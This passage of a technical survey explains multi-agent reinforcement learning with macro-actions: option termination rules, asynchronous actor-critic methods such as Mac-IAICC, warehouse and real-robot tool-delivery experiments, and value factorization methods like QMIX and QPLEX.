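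The model assumes that the agent knows the value of each choice, but a taxi has only learned estimates. When two passengers are similar in value, small errors can make a greedy taxi turn back and forth between them, and a penalty for stopping would prevent this even if the taxi were alone. Taxis can also see one another on the grid, so a taxi that holds a steady course may inform the others without any broadcast. Han and colleagues did not run a test to distinguish these explanations.

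Tewari's pricing suggests an improvement to δ. If the penalty grew with how much of the plan changes, it would be small for a short detour and large for a complete change of destination.

### Ending a joint option when one part ends or when all do

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with Concurrent Temporally Extended Actions* (Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan, 2001) reports an earlier experiment that isolates the effect of the termination rule. A single agent walks and handles a key at the same time, so the experiment bears on teams only indirectly. The map is the four rooms of Sutton and colleagues with locked doors added. Getting the key ready takes six steps. An agent that holds the key without using it may drop it, and picking it up again takes longer. The agent loses one point per step.

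Three learners started in a corner and had to reach a particular hallway. One ran a single option at a time. The other two ran a walking option and a key option together and differed only in whether the pair ended when either option finished (the "any" rule) or when both had finished (the "all" rule).

Both concurrent learners ended with better policies than the learner that ran one option at a time, and the "all" learner's policy was the best. The one-at-a-time learner walked to the locked door and then stood there for six steps while it got the key ready, whereas an agent that overlaps the two options can prepare the key on the way. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan report that the one-at-a-time learner converged faster than the "any" learner.

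They suggest that "all" did better because it allows less parallelism, which makes learning less noisy. The length of the joint options probably matters too. Under "any", a joint option lasts only as long as its shortest part, so pairing a long walk with the one-step action "leave the key alone" forces a new decision after a single step. Frequent interruption may allow better plans in principle, but here the learner that interrupted more learned a worse plan.

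### Why learned stopping rules collapse

In the work above, people designed the options or trained them for a set purpose, such as driving to a landmark. Option-critic instead learns the options' policies and termination conditions together from the task reward. It often produces options that stop after one step, so the agent behaves like one with no hierarchy.

The cause is in the training signal. Option-critic adjusts the probability of stopping according to the option's advantage,

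A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of choosing afresh in state s. A negative advantage raises the probability of stopping, and a positive one lowers it. But if the manager always picks the option with the highest estimated value, V(s) equals that highest value, so the advantage is never above zero. Learning then pushes the stopping probability up whenever another option looks better and almost never pushes it down. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, point out that another option can look better simply because the value estimates are noisy. The reward offers no counterweight, because primitive actions alone can always express an optimal policy.

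Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, proposed penalizing each switch by a deliberation cost η. The training signal becomes A + η, so an option tends to continue unless it is worse than a fresh choice by more than η. If the manager always picks the best option, this is the same rule as δ in dynamic termination. Harb and colleagues justify the penalty by the computation that choosing requires, whereas Han and colleagues justify theirs by the disruption to teammates.

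In experiments on four Atari games, options without the cost soon stopped at every step. With the cost, options in the maze-like game Amidar lasted much longer and ended mainly at intersections, where the agent has a choice to make. Performance depended heavily on the size of the cost. On Hero, one version of the method scored 2,625 with no cost, 20,100 with η = 0.02 and 13,490 with η = 0.03. The right value also depends on the scale of the rewards, and the same must be true of δ.

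Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the task reward from the stopping decision. Their Termination Critic trains each option to end in a small, predictable set of states, while the option's policy still learns from the reward. They compared it with the deliberation cost in a four-room maze whose goal moved every 20 episodes. The Termination Critic learned better, and its options ended in compact regions, while options trained with the deliberation cost tended to end in every state or in none.

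An option with a predictable end point would be easy for a teammate to plan around. But the stopping rule ignores reward, so it gives a taxi no way to respond when another taxi takes the passenger. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not test the rule in teams.

Researchers are still working on the problem for single agents. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) replaces the fixed cost with a learned one that tracks how much better the current option is than its best alternative. In a four-room maze, options trained with no cost lasted 1.5 steps on average, and the agent needed 27 steps to reach the goal. With a cost based on how long an option had already run, options lasted 27 steps but the agent needed 69, so longer options do not necessarily mean better performance. With the learned cost, options lasted 3 steps and the agent needed 19.

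They also moved the goal partway through training in a game where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. Over the next ten episodes, the agent with the learned cost succeeded 52% of the time, against 18% with a fixed cost. Results varied widely across the ten runs of each method, but the difference is consistent with a weakness of the fixed cost, which stays just as high after the old plan has become useless.

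### Stopping a whole team at once

*Option-Critic in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2019) is an early attempt to learn when agents in a team should end their options. The agents also learn the options' policies and when to broadcast, with a penalty for broadcasting. When one agent's option ends, the algorithm picks that agent's next option while holding its teammates' options fixed.

More recent work has moved toward either firmer commitment or forced interruption. *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* (2025) describes joint options that several agents carry out together, such as a pass in a ball game. Agents vote for a joint option by choosing it. If enough agents choose the same one at the same time, its policy controls them until it terminates. Otherwise, they choose again on the next step. The design includes no vote to leave early.

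Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study the opposite case, in which a person's instruction, such as "don't push the box", makes all the agents end their macro-actions at once and choose again. Otherwise, the agents follow the "continue" rule.

This creates a credit problem. Suppose two robots are on their way to push a large box, and the situation they have reached is worth 200 under the normal task but only 20 under the new instruction. An ordinary backup credits the interrupted macro-action with 20, discounted, so the robots learn that approaching the box is a poor choice, although the approach was going well. Lin and colleagues' method, MAVIC, uses the 200 instead. If c is the old instruction, c′ the new one, h′ the history at the interruption and τ the number of steps taken, the target becomes

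r + γ^τ V(h′, c)

in place of r + γ^τ V(h′, c′). Each macro-action gets the credit it would have received had the instruction not changed.

In a box-pushing task, a team trained with MAVIC followed 99% of instructions, compared with 5% for a team trained without it. In a cooking game, the team trained without MAVIC followed 93% of instructions but scored 4 points when given no instructions, compared with 122 for the MAVIC team. The team without MAVIC had learned to avoid a forbidden ingredient or cutting board, and it kept avoiding them when they were allowed. A team trained without instructions scored 152, so MAVIC did not recover all of the lost performance.

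Lin and colleagues also tried removing the new instruction's value without restoring the old one, which treats the interruption as the end of the task. In a warehouse task with interruptions, the team of agents completed 4% of episodes with this variant, compared with 97% with MAVIC. The macro-actions were all written in advance, and the agents could not choose when to stop them. Lin and colleagues leave larger teams and macro-actions that are not predefined to future work.

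## Warehouse robots whose macro-actions end at different times

The factory vehicles and most of the taxis above coordinate by announcing their current macro-actions to one another. Real robots often cannot rely on messages getting through, and each sees only part of the building. *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Tan and Amato, 2022) presents learning methods for such teams. In the most advanced version, the robots train together in a simulator, and afterwards each picks a new macro-action from its own observations whenever its last one ends. The main difficulty is deciding which rewards belong to a macro-action when teammates' macro-actions start and stop during it. Most of the field avoids this problem. *Asynchronous multi-agent deep reinforcement learning under partial observability* (Xiao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) still describes the leading multi-agent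 methods as assuming that all agents take primitive actions simultaneously.

### The MacDec-POMDP

The formal model for this setting is the MacDec-POMDP. Amato, Konidaris and Kaelbling (2014), in *Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*, took the Dec-POMDP and replaced each agent's primitive actions with a finite set of macro-actions. Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*, gave the more general definition that later work uses. A macro-action keeps its three parts, but they now depend on what one agent remembers, because no agent knows the true state:

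- The starting condition depends on the agent's long-term history, which lists the macro-actions it has chosen and what it observed when each one ended.
- The policy and the termination condition depend on the agent's step-by-step history of primitive actions and observations, usually counted from the start of the macro-action.

A macro-observation is what an agent observes at the end of a macro-action. For example, a delivery robot that has just reached a workshop might observe which job the person there is working on. The solution is a set of high-level policies, one per agent, that choose macro-actions to maximize the team's shared reward.

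The semi-Markov backup needs a single moment at which a decision ends, but agents' macro-actions can end at different times. Amato and colleagues therefore compute values one step at a time. Suppose that after the next step agent 1's macro-action ends with probability 0.5 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, independently. Then both agents choose again with probability 0.1, only agent 1 with probability 0.4, only agent 2 with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.4. The value of the current pair of macro-actions is the reward for this step plus the average value of the four continuations, weighted by these probabilities.

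The first algorithms for the model were planners, which need the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. Amato and colleagues wrote one that builds every possible plan out of macro-actions, and a second that keeps only a fixed number of good partial plans at each stage. The second planner's running time grows only linearly with the length of the task, but it may discard the best plan. They solved problems that ordinary Dec-POMDP methods could not, such as four agents meeting on a grid and robots finding their way among obstacles they can move. In the 2019 version, warehouse robots fetch boxes, some of which need two robots, and can send signals that have no preset meaning. The planner works out when to send which signal. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014) reports that task allocation, direct communication and signaling all emerged from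 the optimal solution without being designed separately. The planners were not built for large numbers of agents and could not run without a model of the environment. *Learning for Multi-robot Cooperation in Partially Observable Stochastic Environments with Macro-actions* (2017) was an early attempt to learn instead, and neural-network methods followed.

### Recording the same errand in two ways

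Deep Q-learning replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. After every step, the agent saves its observation, its action, the reward and the next observation in a replay buffer, and the network is trained on samples from that buffer. With macro-actions, most of the saved steps come from the middle of a macro-action, when the agent was not choosing what to do.

*Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Hoffman and Amato, 2020) introduces two buffers for macro-actions that end at different times. Suppose agent 1 runs one macro-action for three steps, while agent 2 finishes one after step 2 and starts another. The team's rewards for the three steps are 0, 5 and 1, with no discounting.

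| Step | Team reward | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Running total for agent 1's macro-action | Running total for the joint macro-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Starts | Starts | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Continues | Finishes | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | Finishes | Starts another | 6 | 1 |

The separate buffer (Mac-CERTs, for Macro-Action Concurrent Experience Replay Trajectories) keeps a running total of reward for each agent. Before training, the algorithm "squeezes" agent 1's record by deleting every row in which its macro-action is still running. This leaves only step 3, with a reward of 6. Agent 2's record keeps step 2, with a reward of 5, and the later step when its second macro-action ends. The algorithm samples the same stretch of time for all agents, which encourages them to learn compatible policies.

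The joint buffer, called Macro-Action Joint Experience Replay Trajectories (Mac-JERTs), treats the team as one agent and keeps a single running total of reward. The agents may never all finish at once, so a joint macro-action ends as soon as any agent finishes. Squeezing keeps steps 2 and 3, with rewards of 5 and 1. This ending only divides the recorded data. Agent 1 is never interrupted and continues its macro-action into the next joint one.

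That carry-over matters when the learner estimates future value. An ordinary Q-learning target uses the best next joint macro-action, even if it requires an agent to abandon a macro-action it hasn't finished. Suppose agent 1 is halfway to workshop 1 when agent 2 finishes. To use invented values, the best pair of macro-actions overall might send agent 1 to workshop 2 and have a value of 30, while the best pair that includes agent 1's current trip has a value of 22. The target should use 22, so Xiao and colleagues take the maximum only over pairs that leave unfinished macro-actions in place. The learner with this correction did clearly better on a 30×30 grid, but the correction made no difference on a 4×4 grid because macro-actions there are short and often end together.

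The joint network needs every robot's observations to choose macro-actions. In *Learning Multi-Robot Decentralized Macro-Action-Based Policies via a Centralized Q-Net*, Xiao, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) used it only to help train a separate Q-network for each robot. Their work builds on the 2020 paper, which had already appeared at a 2019 conference. When a robot's target is computed, the joint network picks the best next joint macro-action, and the robot's own network estimates the value of that robot's part. Each robot therefore learns as if its teammates were about to coordinate well, rather than keep exploring at random.

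### Four learners and their gradients

The 2022 methods are actor-critic methods, which train two kinds of network. The actor Ψ(m | h) gives the probability of choosing macro-action m after history h. The critic V estimates the future reward from a given point. When agent i's macro-action ends, the learner computes δ, the amount by which the outcome beat the critic's forecast, and adjusts the actor along the gradient

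∇J = E[ ∇ log Ψ(mᵢ | hᵢ) · δ ]

A positive δ makes the macro-action more likely the next time a similar history comes up, and a negative δ makes it less likely. The four learners differ in who chooses the macro-actions and how they compute δ.

| Learner | Who chooses | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Mac-IAC (independent) | Each agent, from its own history hᵢ | rᵢ + γ^kᵢ Vᵢ(hᵢ′) − Vᵢ(hᵢ) |
| Mac-CAC (centralized) | One policy for the whole team, from the joint history h | R + γ^K V(h′) − V(h) |
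| Naive Mac-IACC | Each agent, from its own history | R + γ^K V(x′) − V(x) |
| Mac-IAICC | Each agent, from its own history | rᵢ + γ^kᵢ Vᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x) |

Here rᵢ and kᵢ are the reward and duration of agent i's own macro-action, while R and K are those of the joint macro-action, which ends when any agent finishes. The symbol x stands for whatever team-wide information the simulator can supply, such as the true state or all the agents' histories. A prime marks a symbol's value afterwards.

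Mac-IAC is the simplest method. Each agent squeezes its own record into one entry per macro-action and learns alone, so it needs no simulator and no messages from other agents. However, its critic can't separate the effects of the agent's bad choices from those of a teammate's mistakes, and its teammates' behavior keeps changing as they learn.

Mac-CAC treats the team as a single agent whose actions are joint macro-actions. In the gradient, the actor becomes Ψ(m | h), where m is the joint macro-action. The joint choice updates whenever any agent finishes, and agents that haven't finished keep their macro-actions. Treating the team as one agent removes the non-stationarity, but a central decision-maker needs every robot's observations during execution, and the number of joint choices multiplies with each added robot. Some methods compromise by limiting communication. Dolan, Nayak and colleagues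 (2025) report in *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* that their method achieves success and collision rates similar to those of leading baselines with 26% fewer messages.

Naive Mac-IACC applies the standard recipe for centralized training with decentralized execution. Each agent has its own actor, and all the actors learn from one critic trained on the joint records. However, an agent's actor updates only when its own macro-action ends, while the reward in δ covers only the latest joint macro-action. In the timeline above, agent 1's actor updates after step 3 using the reward stored there, which is 1. Its macro-action ran through rewards of 0, 5 and 1, so the reward should be 6. The 5 was stored with the joint macro-action that ended at step 2, when agent 1 had no update due, so it never reaches agent 1's actor. A macro-action that earned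 0, 0 and 1 would have been credited with the same reward.

The value estimate subtracted in δ, V(x), is also wrong because it is taken at the start of step 3, while agent 1 chose its macro-action at the start of step 1. So δ measures only how well the last part of the macro-action went, and the length of that part depends on when a teammate finished. Xiao and colleagues call the method technically incorrect and say it also makes the gradient noisier.

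Mac-IAICC (independent actor with individual centralized critic) fixes this by giving each agent its own critic. The critic takes team-wide information as input, but the algorithm trains it on the reward and duration of that agent's macro-action, so agent 1 gets its 6. The critic's recurrent layer, a running memory, takes in a new joint observation whenever any agent finishes a macro-action, but the algorithm corrects the critic's forecast only when the agent's own macro-action ends. This keeps the memory up to date on teammates without splitting the agent's reward each time one of them finishes.

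A credit of 6 may still be too high, since the 5 could have come entirely from agent 2's delivery. The centralized critic helps with this problem too. If agent 2 was already standing next to the customer with the parcel when agent 1 made its choice, V₁(x) can include the coming 5, and δ stays near zero. Mac-IAC's critic uses only agent 1's own history, so it will often credit the same 5 to agent 1's choice. The centralized critic's correction depends on how accurate its forecast is, and other methods instead divide the team's value among the agents explicitly.

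### Box Pushing: why independent learners settle for less

Xiao and colleagues trained every method 20 times on each task and measured the average return over ten test episodes every 100 episodes. They report learning curves but no table of final scores, so the rankings below are more certain than the sizes of the gaps between methods.

In Box Pushing, two robots stand on a grid with two small boxes and a big one. One robot can move a small box, but the big box moves only if both push at once. Each robot sees only the cell directly in front of it. The team earns 300 for getting the big box to the goal and 20 for a small one, and loses 10 whenever a robot hits the wall or pushes the big box alone. An episode ends when any box reaches the goal. The macro-actions are "move to small box", "move to big box" and "push", plus "turn left", "turn right" and "stay", which each last one step.

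Learners restricted to primitive actions never got beyond moving around. Mac-CAC came close to the best possible return. With Mac-IAC, each robot learned to push its own small box. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the penalty of 10 that the team receives when a robot goes to the big box at the wrong moment, because the other robot's critic cannot identify which robot caused it.

A rough calculation shows how easily this happens. Ignoring discounting, and supposing that a robot gets one try at the big box, the attempt beats a sure 20 only if the teammate joins in with probability p such that

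300p − 10(1 − p) > 20

which means that p must exceed about 10%. A teammate choosing at random among six macro-actions picks "move to big box" and then "push" about once in 36 tries, or 3% of the time, and even then it may arrive at the wrong moment. So early in training the small box really is the better bet. Each robot learns to go there, which makes it an even less likely partner for the other.

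In the 2020 experiments, however, independent Q-learners using macro-actions did learn to push the big box together, and they came close to the best possible return even on a 30×30 grid. The rewards there were 100, 10 and −5, which by the same calculation is slightly less favorable to cooperation. Xiao and colleagues credit the replay buffer, which lets a learner reuse a rare success many times, whereas Mac-IAC discards its experience after each update. The Q-learners also used a smaller learning rate when outcomes were worse than expected, which reduced the effect of penalties for a teammate's mistakes. This probably also helped, though the 2022 paper does not test it.

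The naive critic did almost as well as Mac-IAICC on the smaller grid, but its performance collapsed as the grid grew, while Mac-IAICC stayed near the centralized learner. The lost-reward example would lead us to expect this, since longer trips give a teammate more time to finish its own macro-action before the trip ends. On a 14×14 grid, Mac-IAICC's average return was no longer near the optimum, although several runs found the best plan.

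### Overcooked: 3,375 joint choices

In the Overcooked task, based on a video game about running a kitchen, three agents make a salad of lettuce, tomato and onion on a 7×7 grid and carry it to a delivery counter. They don't know the recipe, and each agent sees only the 5×5 area around itself. The reward is 200 for delivering the salad and 10 for chopping a vegetable, with a penalty of 5 for delivering the wrong item and 0.1 for every step.

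The agents have five primitive one-step moves and a longer list of macro-actions, such as "get tomato", "go to cutting board 1", "chop" and "deliver". On a map with a wall down the middle, they can also pass things across a counter, for a total of 15 macro-actions. Three agents then have 15³ = 3,375 joint choices of macro-actions, compared with 5³ = 125 for primitive moves. Macro-actions can therefore make each joint decision much harder, but they help because the agents make far fewer decisions.

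The centralized Q-learner, which has to estimate a value for every joint choice, lost the advantage here that it had in Box Pushing. Mac-CAC did better but learned more slowly than Mac-IAC, which did well on both of the main maps. Xiao and colleagues explain that the kitchen work splits into separate jobs, with one agent able to fetch a plate while the others chop, so the full team's observations are mostly redundant. Independent learning thus succeeded where the agents could mostly ignore each other, but failed in the task that needed two robots at the same spot at the same time. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues made a similar distinction between a task with two trash-collecting robots and one with ten robots leaving a room.

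Mac-IAICC had to train three critics, and on the open map it learned more slowly than the naive learner at first but ended with slightly higher and steadier performance. On the walled map it did best by every measure. The wall keeps trips short, so macro-actions end more often, and each ending cuts off another piece of a teammate's reward in the naive critic's records. On a third map, Mac-IAICC learned a suboptimal plan. One agent kept going through a narrow passage to fetch a vegetable itself when it should have stayed put and received vegetables over the counter.

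### Delivering tools to people at work

The Warehouse Tool Delivery task is closest to the setting that motivated the research. People in separate workshops each assemble something in four stages and need a new tool for each of the last three. A robot arm in the tool room finds tools and hands them to mobile robots, which deliver them. Searching for a tool takes the arm six steps, handing one over takes four, and waiting takes one. A mobile robot can go to a workshop, go to the tool room, or go to the arm and wait there for up to ten steps. It learns what a person is working on only by visiting the workshop. The team receives a reward of 100 for each correct delivery, minus 20 if the person was already waiting. It loses 1 at every step and 10 if the arm tries to pass a tool to a robot that isn't there.

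The researchers tested five versions, with two to four people and two or three mobile robots. Mac-IAC did worst in most of them. The arm's rewards arrive long after its choices and depend on what the mobile robots do in between, so the arm has trouble learning from local information which tool to look for. In all five versions, Mac-CAC learned fastest at first and then got stuck in a mediocre plan. The naive critic matched Mac-IAICC with two people and two mobile robots. With more people it fell well behind Mac-IAICC, and with four people and three mobile robots it did worse than Mac-IAC. In that version, other robots nearly always finish several macro-actions while one robot travels between rooms.

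In another experiment, there were still two people, but they worked faster, at 18 steps per stage. The arm needs ten steps per tool, so six tools take at least 60 steps, but each person needs the last tool by step 54. Even with a perfect plan, someone has to wait and the team incurs some penalties. The naive learner became much worse and less stable under the noise from these penalties, while Mac-IAICC held up.

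Mac-IAICC learned mostly sensible plans. When one of two people worked much faster than the other, the arm served the faster one first. In an episode with three people that Xiao and colleagues illustrate, the fast worker ran out of work while a robot carried the tool that worker needed to the wrong workshop, found that nobody there needed it, and went back to the tool room. The robot then returned to the same workshop with a second tool, which was needed there, before delivering the first tool to the fast worker. Better credit assignment during training doesn't let a robot observe more while it works.

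Every episode also starts from the same position, and the world responds the same way each time, so the robots only memorize the fixed order in which people need tools. The experiments show that the method finds good schedules, but not whether one trained policy could handle a building or a recipe it had not trained on.

Some evidence suggests that the policies tolerate changes in robot speed. In the 2020 work, Xiao and colleagues trained a centralized policy with mobile robots moving at speed 0.6, then ran it at 0.8 without retraining. At the lower speed, one robot waited at the table to carry two tools in one trip. At the higher speed, it left immediately with the first tool, and the other robot returned in time to fetch the next. Both plans were optimal for their speeds. A policy that acts when a macro-action finishes can adjust like this more easily than a fixed timetable could.

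### A Fetch arm and two Turtlebots

Xiao and colleagues then ran the two-person version on real robots. The arm was a Fetch, a mobile robot with one manipulator, and the carriers were two Turtlebots, small wheeled robots. They divided an open area into a tool room, a corridor and two workshops. In each workshop, a person assembling an IKEA table needed a tape measure, a clamp and an electric drill, in that order. Each robot ran its own policy, trained in simulation with Mac-IAICC.

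In the reported trial, the Fetch first found two tape measures, then two clamps, then two drills. Collecting one person's whole set first would have left the other person waiting. The Fetch handed each tool to whichever Turtlebot arrived first, and kept searching when none was there. The Turtlebots mostly served the nearer workshop and carried tools one at a time. The robots did not share their plans with each other.

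The paper describes a single trial and gives no success rate, so the result is only a demonstration. The robots learned only which macro-actions to choose. Existing navigation software drove the Turtlebots, and motion-planning software moved the arm. A tracking system supplied the number of tools on the table and each person's progress, which the robots could read only in the right room, as though they had seen them. *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2022) also describes an earlier trial, with policies from the Q-learning method that uses a joint network as a training aid. To the researchers' knowledge, that was the first run of decentralized macro-action policies from deep reinforcement learning on a team of real robots.

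### Single steps and long errands in one menu

In Cooperative HRL, a vehicle's single moves are in the lower layers of the task graph, where the root can never choose them. In a MacDec-POMDP, a single move can be a one-step macro-action available alongside longer ones, so the high-level policy can pick "get plate" at one decision and "move down" at the next. Agents can also act at different levels at the same time. In one Overcooked episode, an agent takes a single step down to clear the way while a teammate carries lettuce to a plate. The first agent decides again on the next step, while the teammate doesn't decide until its macro-action ends.

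This mix of single steps and long macro-actions harms the naive critic most. While one agent moves step by step, the joint macro-action ends at every step. If a teammate is carrying out a ten-step macro-action, the naive critic credits it with only the reward from its last step. Squeezing removes no rows from the joint buffer during this time, because every row marks an ending. Mac-IAICC's records for the ten-step macro-action are unaffected, since they depend only on when that macro-action ends.

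Amato and colleagues showed that adding every primitive action to each agent's macro-actions guarantees that the best overall plan is still available. They also thought it rarely made sense, because a planner would then search the same enormous space as it would without macro-actions. The drawback is smaller for a learner, which samples plans without enumerating them and so mainly has more choices to explore. In Overcooked, the extra actions raise the number of choices from ten to fifteen.

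The guarantee also requires *all* the primitive actions, and Box Pushing leaves out "move forward". A robot can move ahead only by choosing "push", which continues until the robot meets a wall, runs into the big box alone or gets a box to the goal, so no policy over these macro-actions lets it take one step forward and then look around.

### Who writes the macro-actions

All of these experiments assume that the macro-actions are given. Xiao and colleagues justify this by arguing that real robots come with controllers for navigation and grasping, and that ordinary reinforcement learning also takes its primitive actions as given. This defense is fair for the Fetch and the Turtlebots, whose controllers already existed, but weaker for the simulated tasks, where the researchers wrote the macro-actions for the experiments.

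Those macro-actions have much of the solution built in. "Move to big box" takes a robot to a spot directly below the big box and leaves it facing the box, so the pair only has to push at the same time. "Get tomato" sends the agent to where it last saw the tomato, checks the original spot if the tomato is gone, and gives way if a higher-priority agent needs the same cell. In the warehouse, each mobile robot has its own waiting place by the arm so that the robots never collide. The large gap between macro-action and primitive-action learners therefore reflects the designers' knowledge as well as the algorithm. The researchers acknowledge this in the 2020 paper for a simpler task, in which two robots chase a target. They say the macro-action version makes the problem easier because it has only two choices, "move to target" and "stay".

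The comparisons among the four learners don't have this problem, because all four used the same macro-actions. They strongly support Mac-IAICC over the naive critic, which fails in large grids, walled kitchens and busy warehouses, as we would expect from the lost-reward argument.

The 2022 paper leaves learning the macro-actions themselves to future work. It reports that an early attempt, *Option-Critic in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, performed poorly even in small grid scenarios because learning both levels at once is hard. Another approach is to have a manager learn to set goals. With either approach, Mac-IAICC would face non-stationarity, because the macro-actions would change while it learned to choose among them. A Q-learner with a large replay buffer would be worse off, since it would keep learning from records of macro-actions that its robots no longer carry out in the same way.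 Mac-IAICC clears its records after each update, which should limit the damage, but the robots then have to gather new experience every time.

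## Dividing a team's value among overlapping macro-actions

Mac-IAICC credits each agent with everything the team earns during that agent's macro-action, and its critic has to estimate how much of that reward would have come anyway. Value factorization instead learns a single estimate of the team's value, built from one value per agent. After training, each agent uses its own value to choose macro-actions.

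### One value per agent

The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the pieces up:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here h is the joint history of all n agents, hᵢ is the history of agent i, and a is the agents' joint action. During training, the algorithm compares the sum with an ordinary Q-learning target computed from the shared reward and uses the error to update every agent's network at once, so no agent needs its own reward.

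The pieces are useful only if agents that choose separately end up with the combination that has the highest team value. This requirement is the individual-global-max condition, or IGM:

argmax Q(h, a) = ( argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

where argmax means "the choice with the highest value". A sum always meets the condition, because raising one term raises the total. The condition also makes learning cheaper. The three cooks in Overcooked have 3,375 joint choices of macro-actions, but a learner with a factored value finds the best one by searching three lists of 15.

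If we add 5 to all of agent 1's values and subtract 5 from all of agent 2's, the sums and the agents' choices stay the same. Each value is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the same agent's other options, not as a forecast of reward, so Amato calls these values utilities. In *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN*, Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues (2026) object that such utilities have no clear interpretation as values, and propose a way to train decentralized agents without factorization.

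### Non-negative weights in QMIX

QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network, a small neural network that computes the team's value from the agents' values. Its weights can't be negative. To see why, suppose a robot arm can search for a drill or a clamp, and a carrier robot can go to workshop 1 or 2. In this example, the mixing network multiplies each robot's value by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 1. The numbers are invented.

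| Arm's choice (value) | Carrier's choice (value) | Team value, weights 2 and 0.5 | Team value, weights 2 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill (4) | Workshop 1 (1) | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Drill (4) | Workshop 2 (3) | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Clamp (2) | Workshop 1 (1) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Clamp (2) | Workshop 2 (3) | 4.5 | 1.5 |

With weights 2 and 0.5, the best combination is the drill and workshop 2, which the robots would also choose using only their own values. With a negative weight, the best combination is the drill and workshop 1, but the carrier would choose workshop 2 using only its own values. The constant can have either sign because it shifts every row equally.

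The weights also set each robot's share of the credit. Suppose the team picks the drill and workshop 2, and the learning target is 10.5 but the estimate was 8.5. Training multiplies the error of 2 by each robot's weight to correct that robot's value, so the arm's correction is four times as large as the carrier's. In the full method, the mixer has more than one layer, and a second network generates its weights from the simulator's true state, so the shares can vary with the situation.

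It's unclear how much the state contributes to the performance of factorization methods. In *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024) replaced the state with constant or random vectors, and the methods sometimes performed as well or better.

### A game that QMIX cannot fit

A drawback of non-negative weights is that a teammate's behavior can never reverse an agent's ranking of its own options. In a one-shot version of the big-box task, for example, pushing together earns a reward of 100 and pushing alone earns −10.

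| | Agent 2 pushes | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 pushes | 100 | −10 |
| Agent 1 waits | −10 | 0 |

Agent 1 should push if agent 2 pushes and wait if agent 2 waits, so no mixer with non-negative weights can fit all four entries. What the agents learn depends on which entries they see most often. Suppose they explore independently and agent 2 pushes with probability p. For agent 1, pushing is better than waiting by 110 when agent 2 pushes and worse by 10 when it doesn't, so the best-fitting sum ranks pushing first only if

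110p − 10(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must exceed about 8%. If the agents seldom push early in training, both learn to wait, and the team earns nothing.

QPLEX can represent this game. It splits each agent's value into Vᵢ, the value of the agent's best option, and an advantage Aᵢ, which is zero for that option and negative for the others. It then computes

Q(h, a) = Σ [ Vᵢ + λᵢ(h, a) Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ]

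where each weight λᵢ is positive but may depend on what the whole team does. Let V₁ + V₂ = 100, and give waiting an advantage of −1 for both agents. If the weight is 110 for an agent that waits while the other pushes, and 50 for each agent when both wait, the four team values are 100, 100 − 110 = −10 (twice) and 100 − 50 − 50 = 0. Pushing is each agent's own best choice, as IGM requires.

In theory, QPLEX can represent every team value that satisfies IGM. However, the usual implementations compute the weights from the state instead of the joint history, and Marchesini and colleagues argue that they therefore can't represent all of these values. QTRAN, an earlier alternative, lets the sum of the agents' values differ from the team's value. Its training penalties push the sum, plus a correction term, to equal the team's value when every agent takes its preferred choice, and to be at least as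 high as the team's value for all other joint choices.

Baisero, Bhati and colleagues consider QPLEX needlessly complex. In *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they propose QFIX, a simpler family of methods that extends VDN and QMIX. In the 2025 version, *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition*, QFIX matched or beat QPLEX on a StarCraft benchmark and on Overcooked, with smaller networks and steadier learning. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps simple mixers but factorizes in several rounds, and each round must strictly improve on the previous round's joint choice.

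### When only some agents may choose

These methods assume that every agent makes a new choice at every step. An agent halfway through a macro-action has no choice to make, so the consistency condition has to change. In the macro-action version, Mac-IGM, the algorithm looks for the joint macro-action m with the highest team value given m⁻, the macro-actions that are still running. That joint macro-action must consist of

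- argmax Qᵢ(hᵢ, mᵢ), for each agent i whose macro-action has just ended
- the current macro-action, for every other agent

Suppose the arm finishes a search while the carrier is on its way to workshop 1. Workshop 2 now has the higher value for the carrier, but the carrier can't switch. With weights of 2 and 0.5, the drill is worth 7.5 and the clamp 3.5, so the arm picks the drill. The learning target uses 7.5, although the table contains an 8.5. Xiao and colleagues restricted the maximum in the same way for their joint Q-network.

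A mixer with non-negative weights meets this condition automatically, because it ranks the drill above the clamp wherever the carrier is heading. QPLEX does not guarantee this. In the pushing game, if agent 2 has just begun a long wait, agent 1 should also wait, since 0 is better than −10. But agent 1's own values rank pushing first unless its history gives it some sign of what agent 2 is doing. Ordinary IGM concerns only the best combination overall, which a teammate's unfinished macro-action can make unavailable.

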